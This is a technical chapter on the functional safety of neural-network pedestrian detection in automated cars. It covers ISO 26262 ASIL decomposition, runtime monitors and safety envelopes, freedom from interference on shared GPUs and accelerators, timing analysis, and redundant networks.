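The team must also determine how long each failure may last. Suppose the function takes 60 ms to process an image, the brakes take 300 ms to respond, and the car decelerates at 5 m/s² on a wet road. From speed *v*, it needs a distance of:

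d = v · 0.36 s + v² / (2 · 5 m/s²)

At 50 km/h, this distance is about 24 metres. A person who comes into view at 30 metres therefore appears in about eight images while the car can still stop in time. The delay the arbiter tolerates can use up two of those images.

All eight images show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so whatever causes a miss in the first image may well cause one in the eighth. A detector that misses 5% of the time could therefore miss all eight far more often than the four times in 100 billion expected if misses were independent. A requirement such as Hawkins' 95% of frames needs a second one that limits consecutive misses.

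Spurious objects need their own safety goal. Hawkins points out that needless stops raise the risk of rear-end collisions and can provoke sudden overtaking. If the team rates unjustified hard braking ASIL B, any mechanism that brakes when in doubt helps to meet the ASIL D goal but makes the ASIL B goal harder to meet. Waiting for three matching detections before braking has the opposite effect, because it uses up two of the eight images.

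Performance targets should come from the vehicle level. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, takes account of how many signs the car will meet, and works out how many frames the decision-making component needs for each sign. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this work has already been done. For Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask a person to take over, nobody has yet broken the acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. The requirement in the urban driving example, "must not report an occupied path as free", also lacks a numerical target.

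The failure table will also change during the project. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from the allocated safety requirements, the input space and the safety analyses, and also from insufficiencies that appear in operation.

### The standard's mechanisms for detecting and handling errors

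Salay and Czarnecki assessed whether each error detection and error handling mechanism in the tables of the first edition of ISO 26262 works for machine learning. The 2018 edition presents similar mechanisms in notes to a requirement and bases the choice on the results of the safety analysis, so table numbers in older papers no longer match the standard. A team should check the wording in its own copy before citing it.

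| Mechanism in the first edition | Salay and Czarnecki's verdict | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks of input and output | Machine learning makes no difference | Reject a box that extends beyond the image |
| Plausibility check | Works only as far as a partial specification reaches | Reject a pedestrian four metres tall |
| Detection of data errors | Same limit | Compare the weights with their check value |
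| External monitoring facility | Same limit | A separate processor watches for missing messages |
| Control flow monitoring | Machine learning makes no difference | Confirm that the engine runs every layer in order |
| Diverse software design | Applicable, with different models or different training data | Camera network and programmed lidar check |
| Static recovery | Applicable in the software that runs the model | Restart the engine and reload the weights |
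| Graceful degradation | Applies equally well | Continue at 20 km/h, from which the car stops within about 5 metres |
| Independent parallel redundancy | Applicable, but relies on diversity | Two channels that can each prevent a false "free" |
| Correcting codes for data | Applies equally well | Repair single flipped bits in memory |

Two of the verdicts seem too cautious. A check value over the weights detects a changed bit even without a complete specification of what a pedestrian is, and a watchdog timer needs only a deadline. The partial specification limits mechanisms that have to check the content of the output.

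Some of the favourable verdicts also need qualification. Control flow monitoring can confirm that all layers ran, but it cannot detect that the network missed a person, because the layers run in the same order either way. Reloading the weights repairs a flipped bit, but a poorly trained network will make the same mistake after a restart.

Serban disputes this assessment in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*. He argues that range checks are impossible because a deep network outputs a probability distribution over a very large set of outcomes. He also rejects the idea that software can check such outputs at all, citing research on how hard it is to detect small perturbations of the input. He is right about perturbations, because an image with slightly altered pixels still has the right format and may produce a well-formed list. His claim about range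 checks is too broad for an object detector, since a box outside the image is obviously wrong. Salay and Czarnecki also claim less than Serban suggests, because they limit plausibility checks to what the partial specification covers.

### ASIL decomposition

So far, every component that can contribute to a false "free" inherits ASIL D. Part 9 allows the team to lower the level of some of them. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the team does this by splitting the requirement into redundant requirements, each able to achieve the safety goal on its own, and allocating them to sufficiently independent elements. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, the redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL.

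Part 9 permits three splits of an ASIL D requirement:

- C(D) + A(D)
- B(D) + B(D)
- D(D) + QM(D)

The letter in brackets shows the original level, which still applies when the team integrates the two elements and demonstrates their independence. Decomposition lowers the rigour required for each part, but the overall requirement remains at ASIL D. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) is therefore imprecise in describing decomposition as a way to reduce the overall system safety requirements.

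*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that redundancy requires each part to be able to satisfy the parent requirement. Dividing the work between the parts does not meet this condition. If the network had to find pedestrians and the lidar check had to find vehicles, the car would need both to keep the path safe, so both parts would stay at ASIL D.

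In the urban driving example, the two redundant elements are the detector and the lidar check. The arbiter reports "free" only if neither has found anything, so both must fail before it reports an occupied path as free. The arbiter has no backup and stays at ASIL D, as do the planner and the brake controller.

Under **D(D) + QM(D)**, the lidar check carries ASIL D and the detector is rated QM. The network needs no ASIL methods and may have any structure, provided that it cannot disturb the lidar check. The lidar check must prevent every false "free" up to 30 metres by itself, even if the network is disconnected.

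It may fail that test if a dark coat reflects too little laser light in the rain. The decomposition arguably still holds for malfunctions, because ISO 26262 excludes performance limits like this one. But the team will have to show under ISO 21448 that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it will probably rely on the camera to detect the person in the dark coat. The risk argument would then depend on the camera's network, so the team could not treat that network as irrelevant to safety. The QM rating would cover only the network's malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 8800 would still require evidence of its performance.

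**B(D) + B(D)** assigns ASIL B to both elements. The inference engine, its operators and the processing steps around the network need the ASIL B methods of Part 6, and the team must justify each method that it replaces for the network. The larger change is functional, because the detector must now find everything that can occupy the path, including a fallen branch or a sofa. A network trained on pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, with a vague class for everything else, can improve safety as a QM element but does not meet the requirements allocated to it in this split. The same is true of C(D) + A(D), where the network would carry only ASIL A, because the lower level reduces the rigour of development but the detector must still find the same obstacles.

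Both splits require the elements to be independent. The camera and the lidar work on different physical principles, but fog weakens both. If they share a processor, a power supply or a clock, one fault can disable both. ISO (2018) gives example architectures for decomposition in Part 9, Annex B, and a framework for identifying such dependent failures in Annex C. ISO marked this part for revision in July 2024, and a working draft of its successor exists.

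Requiring both channels to agree also makes the car stop more often, since a false alarm in either one will stop it. *On the Application of ISO 26262* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle reaches a safe state when a faulty function switches off. This is a deeper problem, because an automated car without an attentive driver has to keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere suitable, which rules out places such as a level crossing.

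### Four ways to surround the network

Decomposition assigns an ASIL to each element but does not specify how the elements interact. Salay and Czarnecki describe several architectural patterns for when developing the network with enough rigour is impossible or too expensive. Four of these patterns put conventional software around the network.

In a **safety envelope**, engineers strengthen the safety requirement until they can specify it completely. They implement this stronger requirement in a separate component, which runs beside the network and alone supplies safety-critical information to the rest of the system. The network may improve the driving within the limits that this component sets. The lidar check, which looks for obstacles of any kind, applies the same idea.

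The pattern works only if the car remains usable under the stronger requirement. A car that stops for every drifting plastic bag may not be usable. Salay and Czarnecki say the pattern aims to guarantee safety with a zero error rate, but at best this guarantees only that the program meets its specification. Correct software still cannot detect a dark coat that reflects no laser light.

The **Simplex architecture** began as a design for controllers. Aniculaesei et al. (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, credit it to Sha. A monitor watches a high-performance controller and switches to a simpler, high-assurance controller when the system reaches the edge of a safe envelope. Salay and Czarnecki adapt this to classification by using the trained model as the primary classifier and switching to a conservative, verifiably safe classifier when the model's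 confidence is low. For example, if the network is unsure whether an object is a pedestrian, a programmed rule treats anything less than 8 feet tall as one.

The adaptation makes the pattern more fragile because the decision to switch now depends on the network's own confidence. Salay and Czarnecki note that a common measure of confidence, the distance from the classifier's decision boundary, becomes less reliable for rarer inputs. If the detector misses a person, it produces no bounding box for them and therefore no confidence value that could trigger the switch.

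**Runtime verification with a fail-safe** uses the partial specification to check inputs and outputs while the car is driving. The input must meet the precondition, since the output cannot be trusted otherwise, and the output must meet the postcondition. If either check fails, a monitor with a high ASIL switches the function off and brings the system to a safe state. This works only if the car can still reach a safe state, and it does not detect errors that violate no property in the specification.

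In a **gated classifier**, a programmed version of the partial specification examines each input first and decides the cases it can, and the network decides the rest. In the urban driving example, the program would output "occupied" for any solid lidar return in the path, and the network would decide only when there was none. The pattern suits functions whose safety requirement is the same as the full requirement. Its weakness is that the network handles the hardest cases alone, so it must meet the entire ASIL D requirement for them.

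The same collection contains two patterns of a different kind. Ensembles combine the outputs of several models, and data harvesting collects low-confidence images for later training.

Designers can also combine patterns. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019), the normal driving channel performs a safety manoeuvre when it detects a critical error, and a separate supervisor channel takes over if the error is in the part that should have detected it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) considers a monitor that can switch to a backup, for instance in conditions where the complex function is known to perform inadequately. For a car, heavy rain could be such a condition, and a rain sensor can then trigger the switch before the network makes a mistake.

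### Whether a simple checker relieves the network

Many proposals assume that a small, thoroughly verified checker can meet the high ASIL in place of the network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a strong version of this claim for FAME, a runtime monitor built from formal specifications. The paper describes FAME as a deterministic safety net that keeps the AI's output within a predefined envelope "regardless of its internal state", and as a clear path to certifying AI for the most safety-critical applications.

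The claim holds for some tasks. Suppose the planner in the example were also a neural network, and it proposed a path through a cyclist in the object list. A checker could compare the path with the listed positions and reject it, without anyone needing to know why the planner had proposed it. This check is a short geometric calculation that engineers can specify completely, test thoroughly and develop to ASIL D.

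The claim fails for detection because a checker that reads only the object list must give the same result for identical lists. The list is empty both when the street is clear and when the detector has missed the only pedestrian in view, so the checker must accept both cases or reject both. Accepting them lets the dangerous error through, while rejecting them stops the car even on a clear street. Raising the checker's ASIL doesn't help, because its input lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

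Giving the checker memory helps a little, because it could then require that an object seen in several images at 15 metres does not vanish from the next one. This would catch a detector that loses a person, but not one that never detected the person. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* observes that the loss of a function is usually easier to detect than an erroneous function. Missing a pedestrian is an erroneous function, and it looks exactly like normal operation.

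The checker needs its own perception to find a pedestrian that the network missed. It could run a second network on the camera image, but that network would have the same problem as the first. It could instead use lidar or radar with conventional signal processing, as the example does, but this means accepting a cruder requirement and the sensor's physical limits. The second option is an improvement, but it makes the checker a perception system with performance limits that its ASIL does not measure.

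*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the more modest and more defensible claim that a safety monitor limits the parts of the system that need to be highly trusted. Its template aims to show that this design makes deployment justifiable, or at least improves overall safety. In the example, a path checker would reduce the trust needed in a learned planner but increase reliance on the object list and the lidar result, since it assumes both are correct.

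### Patterns in newer standards and in SAFEXPLAIN

ISO/PAS 8800 covers architectural measures in Clause 10 and Annex G, "Architectural and development measures for AI systems". According to DIN's contents list, Annex G starts on page 147 and is about 15 pages long. Like Annex F, it is informative, so the obligation comes from Clause 10. As Hawkins summarises it, developers must define measures sufficient to fulfil the AI safety requirements and reduce the risk from the remaining AI errors, and must argue that the chosen combination is effective. A project that adopts a safety envelope must therefore show that the envelope catches the errors in the project's failure table.

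*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation among the measures ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. It calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that existing standards, even taken together, do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI groups architectural measures under four headings: detection mechanisms for switching, supervision with constraints that keep behaviour within safe limits, redundancy with ensembles and diversity, and design with statistical evaluation. Among Salay and Czarnecki's patterns, switching broadly corresponds to Simplex and supervision to the safety envelope, but statistical evaluation has no counterpart.

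SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, chose its architectures according to the role of the learned software. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an official summary of the project up to March 2024, distinguishes software that provides complementary safety information, software that intervenes in managing safety, and software that implements the safety function itself. Settling the role before choosing a pattern is useful. Under D(D) + QM(D), the detector in the example would be close to the complementary role, while under B(D) + B(D) it would implement the safety function.

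The project also developed methods for judging whether a prediction can be trusted. CORDIS describes three situations: the input differs from the training data, such as a dog shown to a system trained to identify people; the input is familiar but the model is still unreliable; or the image contains too little information, such as when objects overlap. Each calls for a different response. For example, an unfamiliar input may justify braking, while overlapping objects may only require the car to slow down until the view improves.

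The project's partners applied some of the architectures to an internal case study and were preparing automotive, railway and space cases on an NVIDIA Orin processor. CORDIS reports that relevant entities in the field had assessed the safety lifecycle positively, but this is the project's own account of a development process, not certification of a vehicle. When the project ended, one partner published exida's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) as an open resource, which other teams could use to add causes to a failure table.

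### Production designs with two driving stacks

NVIDIA describes a similar separation in DRIVE AV, its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which is already on sale. In this dual-stack architecture, an end-to-end AI stack handles the core driving, and a parallel "classical" safety stack, built on the company's Halos safety system, adds redundancy and guardrails. Electric Cars Report (2026) repeated this description in January. In a later post, NVIDIA says the two stacks provide redundancy across sensing, planning and execution.

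If the safety stack has its own sensing, it could find obstacles that the AI stack misses, which a checker of planned paths could not do. But a safety stack described as "classical" may still use neural networks for perception, and "redundancy" does not establish independence in the sense of Part 9. An assessor would need to know which sensors and processors the two stacks share, which stack takes priority when they disagree, and which ASIL each one is assigned.

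The independent evidence is a top award for the CLA from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. NVIDIA says that the car's active safety features contributed to the score. Euro NCAP rates the vehicle as a whole, including how well it protects people in a crash. The award supports the claim that the CLA is a safe car by the programme's criteria, but it does not test whether the safety stack catches the AI stack's errors.

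The redundancy will matter more in cars that drive without a person ready to take over. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, a company post by Soares, describes a design intended for future robotaxis that also combines end-to-end AI and classical stacks. It calls the architecture "level 4-ready", meaning ready for a system that needs no human fallback within its operating conditions. In the CLA, an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian both stacks missed. A robotaxi has no such driver, so its safety case needs evidence of how often the two stacks fail together.

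## Keeping the network from disturbing other software

After ASIL decomposition, the arbiter and the planner in the urban driving example stay at ASIL D, while the detector carries ASIL B or QM, depending on the split. Running all three on one computer would be cheapest. AUTOSAR (2023), the industry partnership that standardises basic software for vehicles, summarises the conditions under which Part 6 allows this. The team must either develop all the software on the computer to the highest ASIL present or ensure freedom from interference, which means that components with a lower ASIL cannot cause those with a higher one to fail.

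### Two ways to share a computer

*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, calls these the maximum ASIL design and the mixed ASIL design.

In a **maximum ASIL design**, everything on the example's computer would have to meet ASIL D, including the detector and any logging software. The team needs no partitions, so it loses no computing time to them. Software without a safety task gets one additional requirement, not to disturb the rest. ZVEI considers this design the typical choice when a large share of the software is safety-related.

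The maximum ASIL design is hard to apply to software that contains a neural network. Many of the verification methods for ASIL D do not work on trained weights, and the accelerator's driver and libraries usually come from a vendor whose development process the team cannot examine. ZVEI lists the difficulty of including such black-box software as a disadvantage of the design. It also points out that software developed to an ASIL can still contain errors, and this design has no barrier to stop them from spreading.

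In a **mixed ASIL design**, each element keeps its own ASIL. Without separation, the combined software would be only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy element, so the team adds mechanisms to keep the elements apart and develops them to the highest ASIL on the computer. These mechanisms complicate the design and use some computing time, for example when the processor switches between protected regions. The urban driving example uses this design.

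The mechanisms can either prevent interference or detect it and limit its effects in time. Detection is enough only if the reduced function is still safe. If something disturbs the detector, the car can brake. Disturbing the arbiter is more serious, because the arbiter has to detect the problem and report "unknown".

exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, which is based on the 2011 edition, explains that the coexistence clause of Part 9 (Clause 6 in the 2018 edition) uses "interference" only for cascading failures from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. The term "freedom from interference" is not restricted in this way. Under B(D) + B(D), the detector and the lidar check have equal levels, so a detector crash that disabled the lidar check would fall outside that clause. It would still violate the independence that the decomposition requires, so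 the team must separate these two components as well.

### The three routes of interference

Annex D of Part 6 gives examples of faults through which one software element can disturb another. They fall under memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information.

**Memory.** Post-processing writes the object list into a buffer with room for 64 objects. If a programming error disables the limit check and the code writes 70 entries at a crowded crossing, the last six overwrite the variable where the arbiter stores the lidar result. The arbiter may then read a large distance even though the lidar check had reported an obstacle.

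ZVEI describes several defences of increasing strength. The software can place a known pattern between two memory regions and regularly check that it is intact. It can also keep a second copy of important variables with every bit inverted and compare the two copies before use. The strongest defence is a memory protection unit, a circuit that lets each program write only to the addresses assigned to it. ZVEI says this is typically required at ASIL C and D.

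AUTOSAR's operating system separates software into OS-Applications, which are groups of tasks and related objects. Members of a group can all access each other, so the detector and the arbiter need separate groups. The detector's group should be "non-trusted", meaning it cannot run in the processor's privileged mode or switch off the protection.

A memory protection unit does not prevent every fault the standard lists. The arbiter might read the object list while post-processing is updating it and combine old and new objects. The unit does not block this read because the arbiter has permission to read the list. Post-processing should therefore write each new list into a second buffer and release it only when it is complete.

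To test the protection, engineers install a faulty version of post-processing that tries to write to the first and last addresses of the arbiter's region. They test the edges because a slightly wrong boundary setting exposes only a few addresses. Every attempt must fail and leave the arbiter's data unchanged, and the arbiter must output "unknown" once its 150 ms limit has passed. ZVEI adds a build check in which engineers link the lower-rated code against a dummy module that contains only the permitted interface, so the linker reports every reference to anything else.

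**Timing and execution.** The inference engine waits in a loop for the accelerator to signal that the network has finished. If the signal is lost, the engine stays in the loop, and an arbiter on the same processor core may never run. A defective accelerator could also send the signal thousands of times a second, and the core would spend its time handling interrupts.

Time budgets limit the first fault. In the example, the operating system stops post-processing after 5 ms, and the arbiter treats the list as missing. A watchdog checks that the arbiter sends each signal between 45 and 55 ms after the previous one, so it also detects an arbiter that runs too early. For ASIL C and D, ZVEI adds time-stamped supervision of the program flow to confirm that the steps ran in the right order. It also recommends guarding against excessive interrupts by giving safety-related interrupt routines a higher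 priority and monitoring the arrival rate of the others. Timing supervision can also reveal some hardware defects, such as a faulty clock.

Testers insert an endless loop into post-processing, suppress the completion signal, and trigger interrupts at ten times the normal rate. In each case, they run all other software at full load and measure when the arbiter finishes. They also stop the arbiter to confirm that the watchdog makes the car brake.

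Other software can also disturb the network. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) is about networks that help control a plasma, with deadlines far shorter than a car's. It reports that when four other processor-bound programs competed for the core, one network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines on the processor and 18,937 when it ran on a graphics processor. In the driving example, a late list leads to needless braking rather than a false "free", but the team also has a safety goal against unjustified hard braking.

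**Exchange of information.** The object list may pass through communication software with a QM rating. An error there could alter a distance, lose a message or repeat an old one. The usual defence is end-to-end protection, which combines a checksum with a counter and a time-out. The detector's interface specification already includes a frame counter and a time limit, so only the checksum, which detects altered content, is new. A well-designed 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions.

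ZVEI illustrates the principle with a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stationary. The failure analysis adds a requirement that the software pass on a speed of zero only if the checksum and counter are correct. The arbiter can likewise accept an empty object list from the camera only if its checksum and counter are correct, since this is the message that permits the car to drive on.

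Testers change single bits and drop, repeat, swap and delay messages, and the arbiter must reject each faulty message. They should also check where the sender calculates the checksum. If the communication software calculates it, the checksum cannot detect earlier errors, so post-processing should calculate it as soon as the list is complete.

These mechanisms are available in standard products, but AUTOSAR warns that using its software does not imply compliance with ISO 26262 and that developers can still build unsafe systems with it.

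### What changes on a graphics processor or neural accelerator

The mechanisms above developed around microcontrollers, where one processor runs small programs from known sources. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) reports that Classic AUTOSAR, the version for microcontrollers, has robust mechanisms, while Adaptive AUTOSAR, the version for high-performance computers, faces significant challenges. A perception network normally needs a high-performance computer with a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator.

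**Memory bandwidth and caches.** In compact computers, the processor and GPU often share one memory. A memory protection unit controls which addresses a program may use, but not how much memory traffic it causes, so a program on the GPU can slow programs on the processor. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured this on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with shared memory. A language model on the GPU slowed perception and other robot tasks on the processor by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. The same test caused no slowdown on a server whose GPU has separate memory.

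The GPU outcompetes the processor for memory access because it can issue thousands of requests at once, while the processor issues only a few. Reducing the GPU's active computing units from 48 to 8 did little to protect the processor's tasks. The computer also has no counters for measuring each program's memory traffic and no way to limit that traffic directly.

A car's detector would probably disturb other software less than a language model does. Zhang and Ma's smaller language model reads about 15 gigabytes for each piece of text it generates. The example's network reads its 7 megabytes of weights 20 times a second. Intermediate results add to this traffic, and other networks may run alongside the detector. The measured factors therefore don't predict the effect in a vehicle, but NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Thor modules share memory between processor and GPU in the same way, so a team has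 to measure the effect on its own computer.

Two jobs on separate parts of one GPU can also slow each other. *PairSight* (2026) approximates the running time of a network operation as:

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss · (L_base + Q_shared)

Here *T_compute* is the time for arithmetic, *N_miss* the number of accesses to the shared cache and memory, *L_base* the normal wait per access, and *Q_shared* the extra wait that other jobs cause. Suppose an operation needs 3 ms of arithmetic and makes 20,000 accesses of 100 nanoseconds each, so it takes 5 ms. If other jobs add 200 nanoseconds to every access, it takes 9 ms. Operations that are mostly arithmetic can overlap much of this wait with their calculations, so the slowdown depends on the operation as well as the jobs competing with it.

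*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that on NVIDIA's Orin, some ways of dividing the processor's cache among programs slowed a vision program more than leaving the cache undivided. Interference was much weaker between programs on different clusters of processor cores, so running the arbiter and post-processing on different clusters is a sensible first step.

**Hardware and software partitioning.** NVIDIA offers three ways to run several programs on one GPU.

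| Method | What it divides | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Computing units | Memory bandwidth and second-level cache; no isolation from errors in other programs |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Computing units and memory | The link to the processor, a cache for address translation, a pool of hardware counters |
| Green Contexts | Computing units | Memory, data buses and the power supply |

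*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes the limits of MPS. For MIG, *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) names the link and the translation cache, and *PAGE404* (2026) names the counters.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested all three with image classifiers. They first found the highest rate at which a network could run alone without missing a deadline. They then started a second network, raised its rate step by step, and counted how often the first one finished late. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, MIG kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network, but some results from the largest networks were still late.

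MIG is not available on the smaller Jetson boards, so the team tested Green Contexts there. On the Orin Nano, the isolation failed because of the board's power limit, not memory. Two networks together drew about 20 watts, which is the limit, and the GPU's clock dropped to nearly half its maximum. On the larger Orin AGX, which had more power available, the isolation was close to what MIG achieved on the A100. Interference tests for a vehicle should therefore use the production power settings and the highest permitted temperature.

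This procedure is a good model for a vehicle project, but it needs many more runs. Martín and colleagues accepted a rate after three batches of 1,000 inferences without a late result. If the runs are independent, that gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 results are late. At 20 images a second, a result could still be late every 50 seconds.

An accelerator uses direct memory access to read images and write results without going through a processor core, so the core's memory protection unit doesn't check these transfers. A network job with a wrong output address could overwrite the arbiter's data, even though the detector's code can't access that data. A separate circuit, the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), can restrict the addresses that each device may use. The architect should give the accelerator only read access to images and weights and write access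 to its working memory and output buffer. Testers then submit a job with an output address in the arbiter's region and confirm that the IOMMU blocks the write. The IOMMU can also become a point of contention, the subject of *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025).

**Vendor drivers.** Part of an accelerator's driver usually runs in the processor's privileged mode, with full access to the hardware. ZVEI advises treating such software as a higher risk, for example by developing it to the required ASIL. Developing a large driver from another company to that level is rarely possible. If the driver and the arbiter share an operating system, a driver error can bypass all the memory protection described above.

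The team can run the driver and the network in a virtual machine, under a hypervisor developed to ASIL D. Another solution is a safety island, which Arm's *Apply ISO 26262 and ASIL levels* describes as an isolated computing domain that runs safety-critical control logic independently of the main system. In the example, the arbiter and planner could run on the island and receive the object list as a protected message. They would then no longer compete with the network for a processor core. The team would still have to check whether the island shares memory, power or a clock with the main system.

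### A timing example

Most accelerators cannot pause a job and resume it later. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (2025) attributes this to limits on power and chip area, which lead designers to omit the necessary circuits. Priority levels alone do not let a higher-priority job interrupt a running one. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), Apple's accelerator has eight priority levels but still completes each task it has started.

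Suppose the team adds a path checker, which compares the planned path with known obstacles, and runs it on the same accelerator as the network. In this example, with invented numbers, the checker starts every 20 ms, needs 5 ms and must finish before its next start. The network runs every 50 ms and needs 25 ms for each image. The inference engine submits the work for each image as several jobs, and the checker has priority whenever a job ends.

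In the worst case, the longest network job starts just before the checker is ready. The checker's finishing time is then:

R = B + C

*B* is the length of the longest job that the accelerator cannot interrupt, and *C* is the checker's running time. The deadline is met only if *R* is at most 20 ms.

| Longest network job | Checker starts | Checker finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ms | 12 ms | 17 ms | In time, with 3 ms to spare |
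| 16 ms | 16 ms | 21 ms | 1 ms too late |
| 12 ms, with the checker slowed by a factor of 1.7 | 12 ms | 20.5 ms | 0.5 ms too late |
| 4 ms, after splitting the jobs | 4 ms | 9 ms | In time, with 11 ms to spare |

The average load would not reveal the problem. The network uses the accelerator half of the time and the checker uses it a quarter of the time, so the accelerator is idle a quarter of the time even in the design that misses the deadline. The third row uses the lower end of the slowdown that Zhang and Ma measured on a processor, and it shows how memory traffic can use up a margin that looked adequate when engineers tested the checker alone.

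Jobs of this length are realistic. In *Hummingbird* (2026), single GPU programs within neural networks ran for between a few microseconds and tens of milliseconds. The measured time should also include the time taken to start each job. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025), this startup time grew with the number of competing processes.

The team can split the network into shorter jobs, as in the last row. In Zhang and Ma's experiments, the worst-affected processor task missed 84.8% of its deadlines when the software could pause a model only after a complete pass through all its layers. Their scheduler divided the work at layer boundaries and limited memory traffic, which kept every task's miss rate below a target of 2%. That target suits the robots they had in mind, but at a 2% miss rate, a checker that runs 50 times a second would miss one deadline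 every second.

A fixed schedule is another option. If the 16 ms job always starts just after the checker has finished, it runs from 5 ms to 21 ms. The next checker run, due at 20 ms, finishes at 26 ms, only 6 ms after it was due. This requires control over when each job starts, which vendor libraries may not provide. *UrgenGo* (2025) describes a way to control job starts in driving software without access to the libraries' source code, and reports that it cut the rate of missed deadlines by 61%. For an ASIL D checker, the number of remaining misses matters more than the reduction. If the team cannot bound *B* convincingly, it should move the checker to another processor.

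### Two outputs from one shared backbone

Developers often save computing time by having several outputs share part of a network. A large group of layers, the backbone, converts the image into an array of numbers called features. Smaller groups of layers, the heads, each derive one output from these features. Suppose the detector has one head that draws boxes around objects and another that marks free road surface. The team wants to count the heads as two elements and split the safety requirement between them.

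Each head can count as an element, because the definition quoted in LDRA's *How AI impacts the qualification of safety-critical automotive software* covers any part of a system, down to hardware parts and software units. The difficulty is what the heads share.

Both heads use a feature *f* that normally has the value 0.9 when a person stands ahead. The box head reports an object if 2.0 · *f* − 1.0 is positive, and the road head marks the path as occupied if 1.5 · *f* − 0.6 is positive. At 0.9, the results are 0.8 and 0.75, so both heads detect the person. If an error in the backbone lowers *f* to 0.1, the results are −0.8 and −0.45, and both heads miss the person.

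Memory protection does not help here, because both heads are allowed to read the features and neither writes to memory it shouldn't. A checksum calculated over the wrong features will match them. If each head gets its own copy of the features, both copies will contain the error.

Retraining creates a second connection. Developers usually train both heads together by minimising a combined error:

E = E_box + λ · E_road

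The factor λ sets how much the second task counts in the sum. Training adjusts the backbone's weights to reduce the whole sum, so a batch of images with wrong road labels also changes the features the box head depends on. The box head can then start to miss people even though nobody has changed its code or weights.

The definitions in ISO 26262 give different answers for decomposition and coexistence, although applying them to network heads is an engineering judgement. The two heads cannot count as sufficiently independent elements for decomposition. Even if neither head can disturb the other, one error in the shared backbone can make both fail, which is a common cause failure.

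Heads with different safety ratings can coexist on one backbone under stricter conditions. Suppose the second head reads road signs for a dashboard display and has a QM rating. The backbone must then carry the same ASIL as the box head. The sign head may read the features but not write to them, and it needs its own time budget. The developers must freeze the backbone before they train the sign head, so that QM data cannot alter safety-related weights. If they later retrain the backbone, they have to verify the box head again, even if they only wanted to improve sign reading.

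### What separation does not show

A network that disturbs no other software can still produce wrong output about the path. Suppose the detector passes every test described above but sends an empty list while a person stands 20 metres ahead. The separation mechanisms can all work correctly and still miss this error, because none of them checks the list against what is actually on the street.

LDRA, which sells software testing tools, recommends confining machine-learning code to its own elements and checking the ranges and flow of their output data. These checks catch malformed output, but they accept an empty list, as do the range checks in the interface specification.

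Separation reduces the work needed after a change. If the team retrains the network without altering its layers, number format or interface, the earlier tests of memory protection and message handling remain largely valid. If the layer structure changes, the team has to measure timing and contention again, because the jobs' run time and memory traffic change too. The team has to repeat the detection tests after every retraining.

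## Using redundant networks and measuring their independence

In the urban driving example, the detection network's only backup has so far been the lidar check. Suppose the team adds a second neural network, and the arbiter reports "free" only if neither network nor the lidar check finds anything. The benefit depends on how often both networks miss the same person.

ISO 26262 uses "independence" to mean the absence of cascading and common cause failures. In statistics, two failures are independent if one doesn't change the probability of the other. Engineers may find no shared cause of failure in two networks that detect people, yet both networks may still miss the same people far more often than they would by chance. A team can multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both networks miss the same person only if the misses are statistically independent.

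### What each kind of redundancy covers

| Option | Faults it can cover | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | A random hardware fault in one copy | Everything the network learned wrongly; errors in its code |
| Ensemble: same design and data, different random starting weights | Some borderline misses | Gaps in the training images, wrong labels, faults in shared code or in the camera |
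| Different architectures | Weaknesses of one design, such as losing small objects at coarse resolution | Shared data, shared labels, the camera |
| Different training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one dataset | Gaps common to both datasets, scenes that are hard for any camera |
| Different sensors | The physical limits of one sensor, such as glare in a camera | Fog, shared calibration, shared clocks |

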